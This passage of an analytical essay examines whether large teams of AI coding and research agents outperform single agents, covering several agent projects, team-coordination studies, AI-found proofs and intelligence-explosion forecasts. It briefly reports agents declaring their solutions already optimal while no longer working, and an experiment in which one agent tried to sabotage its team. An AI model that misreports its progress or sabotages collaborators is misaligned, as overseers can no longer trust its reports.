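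Outside readers found the scale of the project more impressive than the browser. Willison (2026) notes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that when Cursor announced the browser, its automatic build was failing and the project had no build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, Willison could open web pages that were legible but had obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign floating near Google's search button. JavaScript did not work because an agent had switched it off while other agents were still writing that part.

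Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates the code 2.1 out of 5 for architecture and 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, the latter among the worst 5 percent of the systems the firm sees. The firm, which sells tools for measuring code quality, estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. It counts more than three million lines, while Lin reported over one million, and equates them with 110 person-years of work by average developers, though a good team might need much less code. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, the former Mozilla engineer Oliver Medhurst points out that the browser engines Ladybird and Servo do much more with about a million lines each.

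The program's structure also slowed the agents down. In a later run, they reorganised it into many self-contained parts and then worked several times as fast, spending far less time waiting for code to compile.

### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that sixteen agents had written a compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions a processor can run. Carlini wanted it to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites. However, the programs it produced were less efficient than those from GCC, a standard compiler, even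 with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations, but new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked.

The team had no manager. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file for it, and if two agents chose the same task, the second had to pick another. The file locked only that task, whereas Cursor's agents had waited their turn to use a single list.

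At first the work was easy to divide. Each agent took a different failing test from the test suite, and later a different small program to compile. The agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, a single huge program that fails as a whole. All sixteen ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini used GCC to divide the work again. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the agent could narrow the selection until it found the faulty file.

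Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of 4,000 files cause faults. A team that compiles all 4,000 with its new compiler always hits the same fault first. A random selection of 200 files contains one faulty file on average, and an agent that keeps halving the selection can find it in about eight builds. Sixteen agents with different selections will mostly find different faults. In the actual project, some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and those took further searching.

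As with the addition of long numbers, a different method shortened the critical path. But this method required a finished compiler to compare against, and a team writing the first compiler for a new language wouldn't have one.

### From 64 agents to a thousand

In July 2026 Cursor had teams of AI agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, some using its old team design and others a new one. Both designs had the same models and the same amount of time. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that after four hours the new teams passed between 73 and 85 percent of a test suite that the agents did not know existed, while the old teams passed between 11 and 77 percent.

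With the model Grok 4.5, the old team made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new team's rate. It also had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which two agents' changes to the same code clash, while the new team had fewer than a thousand in four hours. The worse team would have looked far more productive by a count of commits, which some of the open-source studies used. Poor coordination also made the finished programs longer. With one pair of models, both teams eventually passed every test, but the old team's program took 64,305 lines and the new team's took 9,908.

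The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Cursor's agents now record design decisions in shared documents because planners unaware of each other had built the same component twice. Cursor also added a neutral agent to settle merge conflicts and another to split up files that have grown too large.

The same article describes a larger job, in which 64 instances translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into a different programming language, writing more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that he works there. Willison (2026) found the new version inside Anthropic's own coding product, where a great many people use it daily. This daily use is better evidence of quality than any available for Cursor's browser.

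In November a thousand agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. Anthropic had already produced such a proof in September, when a researcher and dozens of agents took 11 days on a purpose-built platform. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), the November team of one lead agent and 999 helpers took 28.7 hours with general-purpose tools. The agents claimed tasks and shared results through a database, so the lead did not have to deal with the helpers one by one.

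The second team was about nine times as fast as the first, but it used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first proof. It also produced only a third as much text, or about 70,000 tokens an hour for each of its thousand agents. If 50 agents had worked throughout the first team's September run, each would have averaged about 450,000 tokens an hour. Many of the second team's agents may therefore have spent much of their time idle or waiting for the proof checker.

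### Human judgment as the serial step

In all these projects, people chose the goals, wrote the instructions and decided whether the results were good enough. If a person has to do some of this for every part of a job, that person can hold up the rest of the work.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Jacky Liang models a job as a series of decisions. A share ν of them are new, meaning that the agent can't infer what the person wants. The person explains each new decision, checks all the output and corrects mistakes. In Liang's main simulations, explaining a new decision takes one unit of effort, checking any decision takes 0.05 and correcting an error takes 2. The agent gets 95 percent of routine decisions right but only 30 percent of new ones. If a unit is one minute, a job of 1,000 decisions takes this much of a person's time:

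| Share of new decisions | Explaining (minutes) | Checking (minutes) | Correcting (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 230 | 380 |
| 30% | 300 | 50 | 490 | 840 |
| 80% | 800 | 50 | 1,140 | 1,990 |
| 30%, with a better agent | 300 | 20 | 39 | 359 |

Someone who made all the decisions alone, at a minute each, would need 1,000 minutes. Agents therefore save most of that time when few decisions are new, but double it when most are new. The better agent in the last row makes fewer mistakes and catches 80 percent of them itself, so the person spends almost no time correcting but still spends 300 minutes explaining.

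This calculation does not depend on the number of agents. If each decision takes an agent ten minutes, the job takes 10,000 minutes of agent work. One person can keep about 26 agents busy when 10 percent of decisions are new, but only five when 80 percent are. Any additional agents would have to wait.

A job twice as large takes twice the human effort in every row. Liang admits that this mostly follows from the assumptions, since twice as many decisions at the same ν include twice as many new ones. The claim that effort must stay proportional to job size until the agent needs no help at all is more doubtful, because one instruction, such as rounding every amount to two decimal places, can settle hundreds of decisions. Suppose an agent learned as it worked, so that the tenth decision had a one in ten chance of being new and the thousandth a one in a thousand chance. On average, the person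 would explain between seven and eight of the first 1,000 decisions and fewer than one of the next 1,000. Liang considers this kind of learning the most likely way for the model to fail.

Several people can share the judging, but they then have to coordinate. With Liang's values, a job of 5,000 decisions goes fastest with 100 people if they have no AI. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, the best team is 18 people, and it finishes only 1.8 times as fast as the team of 100. Liang assumes that people who produce more also give their colleagues more to integrate. Without that assumption, the speedup would be 3.2 times, so the result depends heavily on an amount of integration work that Liang chose rather than measured.

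The studies Liang cites in support don't test how human effort grows with the size of a job. In one, a randomised trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. That trial used tools from early 2025, which are now far out of date.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Developers' own reports vary widely. *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window* (Oliver Zehentleitner, 2026) describes a program built in 78 hours with seven agents, one of which coordinated the rest. Zehentleitner personally spent 20 to 24 hours on it. If all seven agents worked throughout, that is 23 to 27 hours of agent time for each hour of human time. *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents* (RJ Corwin, 2026) describes agents on several computers working on a video game day and night, completing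 about eight changes a day. Automatic tests can show that the game runs, but a person has to play it to find out whether it is fun, and Corwin plays it for an hour each night.

Software Architecture Gathering's *Six Engineers, Three Days, a Working Platform* (2026) announces a talk about a company that rebuilt the core of its warehouse software within a week. AI checks replaced most human review, and the bottleneck moved from typing code to steering agents, reviewing their output and deciding what "done" means. The speaker lists production readiness among the things the agents got wrong.

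At the other extreme, Lin could start and stop the browser team but could not steer it during a run, so one engineer had some 2,000 agents and supervised none of them closely. The number of agents one person can manage seems to depend mainly on how much of their work that person will accept unchecked, which can be nearly all of it in an experiment but not in a payroll system. Gergely Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, reports sloppier software, more outages and even slower releases as engineers use agents more, which is consistent with companies accepting more code than they can check.

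### Tests and AI reviewers in place of people

Automatic checks can take over part of the human's work. In another of Liang's calculations, where 30 percent of decisions are new, a person spends 370 minutes per 1,000 decisions if nothing can be checked automatically and 80 minutes if everything can. The reduction comes from an assumed rate at which agents correct themselves, but the large projects offer some evidence that the effect is real.

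Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, because agents with a poor test would solve the wrong problem. When new features began breaking old ones, he made the checks on each change stricter. Cursor's rule against errors, by contrast, slowed its agents down, and the difference in scale may explain why. If 1 percent of changes contain an error and each error stops everyone for six minutes, a team that makes 20 changes an hour stops once every five hours, but a team that makes 1,000 stops ten times an hour and has no time left to work. Lin tolerated errors during the work and suggested a separate cleaned-up version for release.

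Cursor also tried giving AI reviewers different information. One read the worker's full record, another only the result, and a third only the existing code. None caught everything, but together they were more reliable, as one would expect of reviewers that miss different problems.

The SQLite project is the best evidence that people don't need to inspect each piece. All four new teams eventually passed the whole hidden test suite, which contains millions of database queries with known answers. But people had already done much of the explaining by writing the 835-page manual. Lin concludes that the scarce input was "the right description of intent".

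Software can also pass its tests without being well designed. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed by the C compiler but argued that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates the coding.

### When the work divided well

All five projects recreated something that already existed. Browsers have public standards, the C compiler had GCC as a reference, SQLite had its manual, Bun had its earlier version, and mathematicians had known a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since 1995. Few decisions were new in Liang's sense, and agents could often check one part without waiting for the rest. Hundreds of agents can evidently work on one program under those conditions. None of the projects tested the harder case of a product whose users don't yet know what they want.

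It is also unclear how much the agents gained from working at the same time. Lin suspects that teams do well mainly because each agent needs to keep only a small part of the job in its context. Cursor could test this by running the same planners and workers one at a time. If the resulting program were just as good, the only benefit of running them together would be speed.

The closest comparison to Cursor's browser is one that a programmer, annoyed by the excitement over Cursor's, built with a single agent in three days and 20,000 lines. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found that it displayed Willison's website correctly except for one missing image. The comparison is uneven because a skilled person steered the single agent throughout and the two browsers did not have to meet the same specification. Still, it suggests that Cursor's million lines are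 a poor measure of what the extra agents achieved.

The compiler's speedup is just as uncertain. If all sixteen agents worked for the full two weeks, one agent would need 32 weeks to run the same 2,000 sessions. But no other agents would have overwritten its repairs, so it might have needed far fewer sessions. Anthropic could measure the speedup by repeating the project with teams of 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents, five times each. If every run cost as much as Carlini's, the experiment would cost about $400,000, roughly two and a half times the cost of translating Bun.

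## Whether many workers can reach an insight that one cannot

Browsers, compilers and databases take a lot of work, but people already know how to build them. A problem that nobody knows how to solve may need a new idea, and it is less obvious that adding workers helps to find one.

### Why numbers might not help

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that some research needs serial time. A researcher follows one line of thought for years, and each idea depends on having absorbed the one before. He thought AI safety research needs a lot of serial time, so hiring more researchers later could not make up for lost years.

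Another argument is that no number of average people equals one far better researcher. An analogy is a high-jump team scored by its best member's jump. Suppose the heights people can clear are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.2 metres and a standard deviation of 15 centimetres. The best of 100 people chosen at random will clear about 1.58 metres, the best of 10,000 about 1.78 and the best of a million about 1.93. An athlete who clears two metres will usually beat all million of them. A million copies of one average jumper would do worse than a million different people, because the copies' jumps would differ only by luck on the day.

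*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar case about AI. Naam, a futurist, accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but thinks they add much less intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. The gains in intelligence "often diminish incredibly quickly" and may stop altogether. Unless agents get much better at dividing problems, he doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest ones. He would like more data and expects to revise his view as it comes in.

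Naam's charts set the gain from one agent to ten as one unit, then extend the curves from 100 agents to a billion. A curve that rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in agents reaches nine units at a billion. If progress grew with the square root of the number of agents, it would reach about 14,600 units. Experiments with a hundred agents are weak evidence for any figure at a billion. Test scores can also level off because no questions remain that the agents might still solve. Noah Smith, who republished the essay, wonders how much the argument matters while the models themselves keep improving.

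### What a group could add

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, expect deep breakthroughs to come from groups of agents that think differently from one another, rather than from a single superintelligent agent. Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, also sees the frontier of AI in what a colony of models can do together. A common argument for this view is that humans together solve problems no individual could, so agents that socialise should too. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) calls this argument hollow, because groups can also be collectively stupid. The analogy settles little either way without an explanation of how a group would get further than its members.

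One way for many workers to reach an insight is to search for it step by step, but success depends largely on whether they can recognise partial progress. Suppose a proof needs five ideas in order, and each attempt at the next idea has a 1 in 100 chance of success. A worker who attempts all five in a single try succeeds about once in ten billion tries. If workers can recognise each correct idea when someone finds it and all continue from there, they need about 500 attempts in total, and a hundred workers would typically finish in eight rounds. But if nobody can tell that the first idea is right until the fifth is in place, they have no progress to share. If a million workers then make one try each, the chance that any of them succeeds is 1 in 10,000.

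Members of a group may also know different things. One investigator of a collapsed bridge may know that a certain steel turns brittle in the cold, while another knows that the builder changed suppliers halfway through, and the explanation may need both facts. Copies of one model have the same training, so combining what they know helps mainly if they have read different material since.

A second worker can also help by checking the first one's work. A worker who gets each step right 98 percent of the time gets a whole chain of 100 steps right only 13 percent of the time. If a checker catches and corrects nine in ten of the errors, the figure rises to 82 percent. If the checker is a copy of the first worker, with similar blind spots, and catches and corrects only half of the errors, it rises to 37 percent.

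In principle, a group of identical copies can't do anything that one copy couldn't do alone, because one copy with enough time and a place to keep notes could play every member of the group in turn. But that might take a century, which would put the problem out of reach in practice. How deep an insight copies can reach therefore depends partly on how fast they work.

### One long chain and many short ones

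For some problems, many short attempts are a poor substitute for one long one. One example is a maze with 30 forks, each with two paths. The right path at each fork depends on the turns so far and takes a minute to work out. Someone with 30 minutes gets through. People with only ten minutes each can work out the first ten forks but have to guess the other 20, so about one in a million gets through. Every extra fork adds a minute to the time the first person needs but doubles the number of ten-minute people needed.

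Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let Me Think!* that when a language model must decide whether a path connects two points in a network, one long chain of reasoning can, on some networks, do as well as exponentially many short ones that vote on the answer. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly that some problems, from mathematical reasoning to the simulation of physical systems, consist of steps that depend on one another and that no parallel method can greatly shorten. Their claim relies on the theory of P-complete problems, so it depends on the unproved assumption that NC and P differ.

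The short attempts at the maze fail because nobody learns from anyone else. Three people with ten minutes each could get through in a relay if the first left a chalk mark at fork 10 and the second at fork 20. The network problem is in NC, meaning that it can be solved quickly in parallel. Workers who exchange results can find which points are within two steps of each other, then four, then eight. The exponential gap therefore applies to workers who think separately and compare only their answers.

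Even when a problem is P-complete and its steps have to be done in order, different workers can do them if each can hand over what it has worked out. Soares's argument is strongest when work is hardest to hand over, as when a researcher has a half-formed idea and cannot yet explain it.

These comparisons also assume that a worker's reasoning stays reliable throughout a long chain. A person who gets tired at fork 15 and starts guessing has no advantage over a relay of fresh people. Today's agents seem to become less reliable over long chains in a roughly similar way.

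### Teams that dilute their experts

A team benefits from a member who has the answer only if the team uses that answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents exercises that psychologists use with people. In one exercise, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon, and the researchers score its ranking against NASA's. In some trials, only one agent received NASA's reasoning. The agents talked for four rounds and then voted.

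In exercises of this kind, teams of AI agents did worse than their expert did alone, even when the researchers told everyone who the expert was. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, but the AI teams tended to compromise between the expert's view and the others'. If the expert ranks oxygen first and three others rank it fifth, the average rank is 4, and with seven others it is 4.5. Consistent with this, larger teams gave their experts' views less weight.

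On five sets of test questions, mixed teams of Anthropic and OpenAI models fell between 6.3 and 41.1 percent short of their expert, which Pappu and colleagues define as whichever model does best on each question. This is a demanding comparison. If two models each answered 50 of 100 questions correctly, with no overlap, a team that answered 60 correctly would beat both of them and still fall 40 percent short of the expert.

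Because the teams tended to compromise, they lost little when one agent tried to sabotage them. But voting is a poor way to recognise an idea that only one member has had. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because a proof checker accepts a correct proof even if only one member believes it. Proof is therefore one of the tasks in Steiner's classification for which one right answer is enough.

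The Moon exercise used small models that were already old in 2026, while the tests with question sets used models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that teams coordinated mainly through clever prompts are unlikely to last. Agents trained to work in teams may learn to defer to whichever member knows best.

### Parallel agents on research tasks

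*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four on open-ended tasks where a program scores each solution. All three arrangements used the same model and total budget. In the first, one agent worked in a single continuous session. In the second, four agents split the budget and worked separately. In the third, four agents could see each other's solutions and restarted three times, keeping only the best solution so far. The table gives averages over three runs.

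| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team of four with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (points, higher is better) | 795,000 | 964,000 | 1,103,000 |
| Optimisation problem (points, higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Code for a simulated processor (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Training a small language model (error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

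Four separate agents beat one on three of the four tasks, but their progress mostly levelled off. In the second half of the budget, they improved by only 1.2 percent on the programming contest and 2.4 percent on the processor code, though they kept improving on the optimisation problem. The agents had become cautious. In the contest, they began with edits of about 100 lines, but the single agent was eventually changing only a few lines at a time. On the processor code, 532 of the single agents' 763 turns produced no new solution.

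This makes the advantage of four agents harder to interpret. Each had a quarter of the budget, so each worked in a shorter session and spent a larger share of it in the productive early phase. One agent that started afresh three times might have gained much of the same benefit. When Tan and colleagues cleared the history of a single agent that had levelled off, it gained 4.5 percent, compared with 1.6 percent if it carried on. A team of four gained 9.2 percent from the same treatment, but spent four and a half times as much. The results support using fresh agents one after another more clearly than running many at once.

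#### Duplicated work

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that added the same feature to the same program and got the same score. They then both worked on the next feature too, although one had posted a note claiming it. In another team's run, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the agents went on to use a billion. They used no tools in 98 percent of the final 1,500 sessions and repeatedly declared their solutions already optimal.

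Zhang and colleagues gave the choice of experiments to an adviser, an agent that reads a fresh summary of the results each round and assigns each worker a specific experiment. The adviser used less than 0.6 percent of the tokens. The workers made less progress in every comparison where the researchers removed its assignments. Central direction doesn't always help, since a manager lowered scores in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Zhang's adviser may do better than that manager partly because software collects and summarises the results, so the adviser doesn't have to handle every worker's reports.

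More workers mainly made the search faster. Using 15 workers instead of one cut the time by a factor of about seven for the same number of tokens. On the processor code, larger teams were 337 cycles behind after a quarter of the budget but finished within four cycles of the smallest team. They reached about the same result sooner, as Naam would expect, although the best number of workers varied between tasks.

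#### Similar ideas among copies

Giving copies different roles is one way to stop them all trying the same thing. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, gave each agent its own approach, background knowledge and set of skills, and let the agents share useful findings. Each agent worked on the whole problem of writing fast code for graphics processors. In seven comparisons, their code took 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time to run than code from agents that worked separately. It took 1.3 to 33.9 percent less time than code from agents that shared findings but had no special roles.

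These ranges imply that sharing findings alone sometimes led to slower code. In the comparison with the 33.9 percent gap, agents with roles produced code at most 27.5 percent faster than separate agents did. The code from agents that only shared findings must therefore have been at least 9 percent slower than the code from separate agents. One likely reason is that a promising early result leads all the agents that see it to try similar approaches.

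When workers average their answers, a standard formula gives the cost of similarity. Suppose n estimates have the same typical error, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent estimates. This is Amdahl's formula with ρ in place of the serial fraction. If ρ is 0.05, a hundred copies are worth 16.8 independent estimators, and no number of copies is worth more than 20. The formula doesn't apply to a search in which one success is enough. There, what matters is whether any copy ever tries the right approach.

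#### Ten thousand runs

In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect tested whether running many experiments leads to new ideas. For two weeks, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, with helpers, took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Contestants could change only the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model during training) and a few related settings. After about 10,000 runs, Claude held the record at 2,930 steps, 2 percent below the best human result of 2,990.

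The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but their best results built on ideas that human contestants had published. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent beat the baseline. Claude found one of the most useful human ideas only because the researchers had to restart it, which made it look at the contest's latest entries.

This fits the view that adding workers produces more work but not deeper insight, but the agents also tested new ideas badly. They sometimes tried a new optimiser without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, so they may have rejected ideas that would have worked. Prime Intellect calls its results a lower bound. It also didn't vary the number of agents, so the failure may reflect the limits of the models of May 2026 more than the number of agents.

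### The proofs of autumn 2026

A few months later, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that, under the standard equations for fluid motion, a smooth flow can develop a singularity in a finite time. At a singularity, the equations stop giving a meaningful answer. The question had been open for about 90 years and was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a group of 10,000 agents found the proof and that a formal version passed a check in Lean.

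According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the effort began with roughly 100 agents and grew to as many as 10,000 at once. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures of 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for its work on this problem.

That is about 48,000 tokens for every message, or roughly half the length of a novel. The agents evidently exchanged a great deal, but they also thought a lot between messages. If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked for 880,000 hours, or a century of work for one agent. The true total must be lower, since the group started small. These totals don't show whether one agent had the decisive idea or many agents built it up between them.

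OpenAI had changed the model as well as the number of agents, using an unreleased one that was much better at mathematics than its best public model. It tried the model on all six open Millennium problems, and the researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The agents used about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. The other five Millennium problems remained unsolved. Many agents and a strong model were therefore not enough for every problem, though OpenAI may have given the others less time.

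People had also contributed before OpenAI began its search. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year with the help of Claude and Codex, and had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI started after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and such a rumour gives a searcher reason to think the search is worth the money. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products may have helped improve its models, a possibility it cannot rule out.

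The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about differently. This conjecture from 1859 limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a simple estimate. It was on OpenAI's list of problems in September, and in November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started in a simpler area of mathematics, then moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

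That sounds like one long line of thought, steered by an expert, in which each stage depended on the last. It is unclear how many instances of Claude took part or how many approaches failed. The finished proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Writing that much code could have involved a lot of parallel work even if the central ideas came one at a time.

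Most of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single agent given a single prompt, so one agent can evidently find new proofs, at least when it can choose from thousands of problems. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that earlier successes left open whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to that doubt because people had named it in advance as a test. Solving a problem chosen beforehand is better evidence of depth than a long list of solved problems, which is good evidence of throughput.

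Single agents, a mathematician working with Claude, and a group of thousands have all produced proofs. But they worked on different problems with different models, so their proofs can't show which arrangement can solve the hardest problems.

### An experiment on depth and volume

A fair comparison would give several arrangements of workers the same model, the same problems and the same number of tokens. Mathematics is a good subject because Lean can check proofs. A researcher could start with 100 statements that have no public proof and that the model has failed to prove in 50 separate attempts.

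A single agent might still be able to prove the statements despite those failures. A model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt will fail 50 times in a row about 8 percent of the time, and at least one of 64 further attempts would then succeed 96 percent of the time. A team of 64 might prove such a statement only because it made more attempts. The experiment therefore needs a group of agents that never communicate, along with three other arrangements.

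| Arrangement | What it would test |
|---|---|
| 64 separate agents | How much comes from extra attempts alone |
| 64 agents that share results | Whether building on each other's ideas adds anything |
| One agent with 64 times as long, which restarts regularly and keeps notes | Whether one worker can do the same in sequence |
| 64 agents from several different models | Whether different knowledge and habits matter |

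If the separate agents proved as many statements as those that shared results, the extra workers would add only volume. If sharing helped but the lone agent did just as well, the benefit would come from building on earlier ideas, which the team would only do faster, and Naam's view would be right about copies. A team of copies would show depth in a stronger sense if it proved statements that both the separate agents and the lone agent missed. If only the mixed team did so, the result would support Singer and Garzino Demo, provided that none of the other models could prove those statements alone.

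The researcher should repeat this with teams of 4, 16 and 256, and rank the statements in advance by how often a stronger model proves them. Without the ranking, the researcher couldn't tell whether a larger team had proved harder statements or only more of them.

At three hours per agent, the four arrangements in the table would take about 77,000 agent-hours, less than a tenth of the maximum that OpenAI's agents could have spent on Navier–Stokes. The lone agent would need eight days for each statement, while the teams would need three hours.

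## How much a large population of AI researchers would speed up AI research

AI research differs from writing a compiler or a report because its results can improve the workers themselves. If researchers make a model more efficient, the same computers can run more copies of it, and those copies can help improve the model again. In an "intelligence explosion", this loop would compress years of progress into months or less. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective computing power, which combines better hardware with more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for roughly the same money after a little more than a year, though research would not necessarily go 18 times as fast.

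### Work that AI barely speeds up

AI 2027 is a forecast of how AI might surpass people at every cognitive task. It estimates that people working without AI would need more than a century to get from an AI that can do any coding job at an AI company to a superintelligence. With AI speeding up the research, eventually 2,000-fold, the estimate falls to a few years at most. Steve Newman (2025) objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work.

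Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work. AI becomes far better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is little help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so progress can speed up at most a hundredfold. Newman thought the hard-to-automate activities might include collecting data, designing tests for models and managing training runs.

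How much this ceiling changes the forecast depends heavily on the 1 percent figure. The table uses the forecast's median estimates and applies the speedup at the start of each stage to the whole stage.

| Stage | Years for people alone | Speedup | Years with AI | Years if the speedup can't exceed 100 | Years if it can't exceed 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
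| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.90 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence at everything | 95 | 250 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 9.50 |
| Total | 117.4 | | 1.82 | 2.39 | 12.08 |

A hundredfold ceiling on the speedup adds only seven months, but if AI can't speed up 10 percent of the work, the ceiling is tenfold and adds ten years. Newman knew of no serious attempt to list all the activities involved, let alone measure each one's share of the work.

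The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that AI 2027's milestones rule out these bottlenecks by definition. A "superhuman AI researcher" does the best human researcher's whole job about 30 times as fast. Even if it is no more skilled than a person at the ten bottleneck activities, and extra copies don't help, it finishes them in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the ceiling on the speedup from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt concluded that any remaining bottleneck would have to be outside the researchers' own work, most likely a shortage of computing power for experiments.

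Newman answered that speed is little use to an AI that is bad at a task. Many fast AIs that choose poor experiments may be worth less than one person who chooses good ones. That is true, but such AIs would not meet the forecast's definition. Newman later conceded this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. Instead, Newman thought the milestones might take longer to reach, because an AI that can do every part of the job is close to one that can do everything, and people have to build it without its help. Newman still found the largest speedups hard to believe, but acknowledged that this intuition might be wrong.

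The hundredfold ceiling therefore applies mainly to the period before AI can do the whole job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this period by separating an AI's efficiency, or how much it gets done per unit of computing power, from the share of research tasks it can do at all. Greater efficiency has the same effect as a larger population of AI researchers, but the tasks that only people can do still limit progress, and in this model some of those tasks always remain.

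The ceiling can still rise quickly. If people have to do 10 percent of the work this year and that share halves every year, the ceiling rises from 10 to 20 to 40. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, or runaway growth, within six years. But they assumed full automation of software research, which Newman expects to take a long time.

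### What a low parallelization exponent implies

Forecasters usually represent the difficulty of working in parallel with the parallelization exponent λ. If λ is 0.4, fifty times as many researchers count as about five times as many (50^0.4), and the 18-fold increase in AI researchers counts as 3.2-fold. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* described 0.4 as about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and traced it loosely to studies of software engineering.

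A low λ slows an intelligence explosion but doesn't necessarily prevent one. In the standard model, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to

R^λ / A^β,

where R is the number of researchers, A is the efficiency that software has already reached, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AIs do all the research on a fixed set of computers, doubling A also doubles R. The growth rate then rises by a factor of 2^λ and falls by a factor of 2^β, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is called r, and Forethought states the condition as r > 1.

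Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

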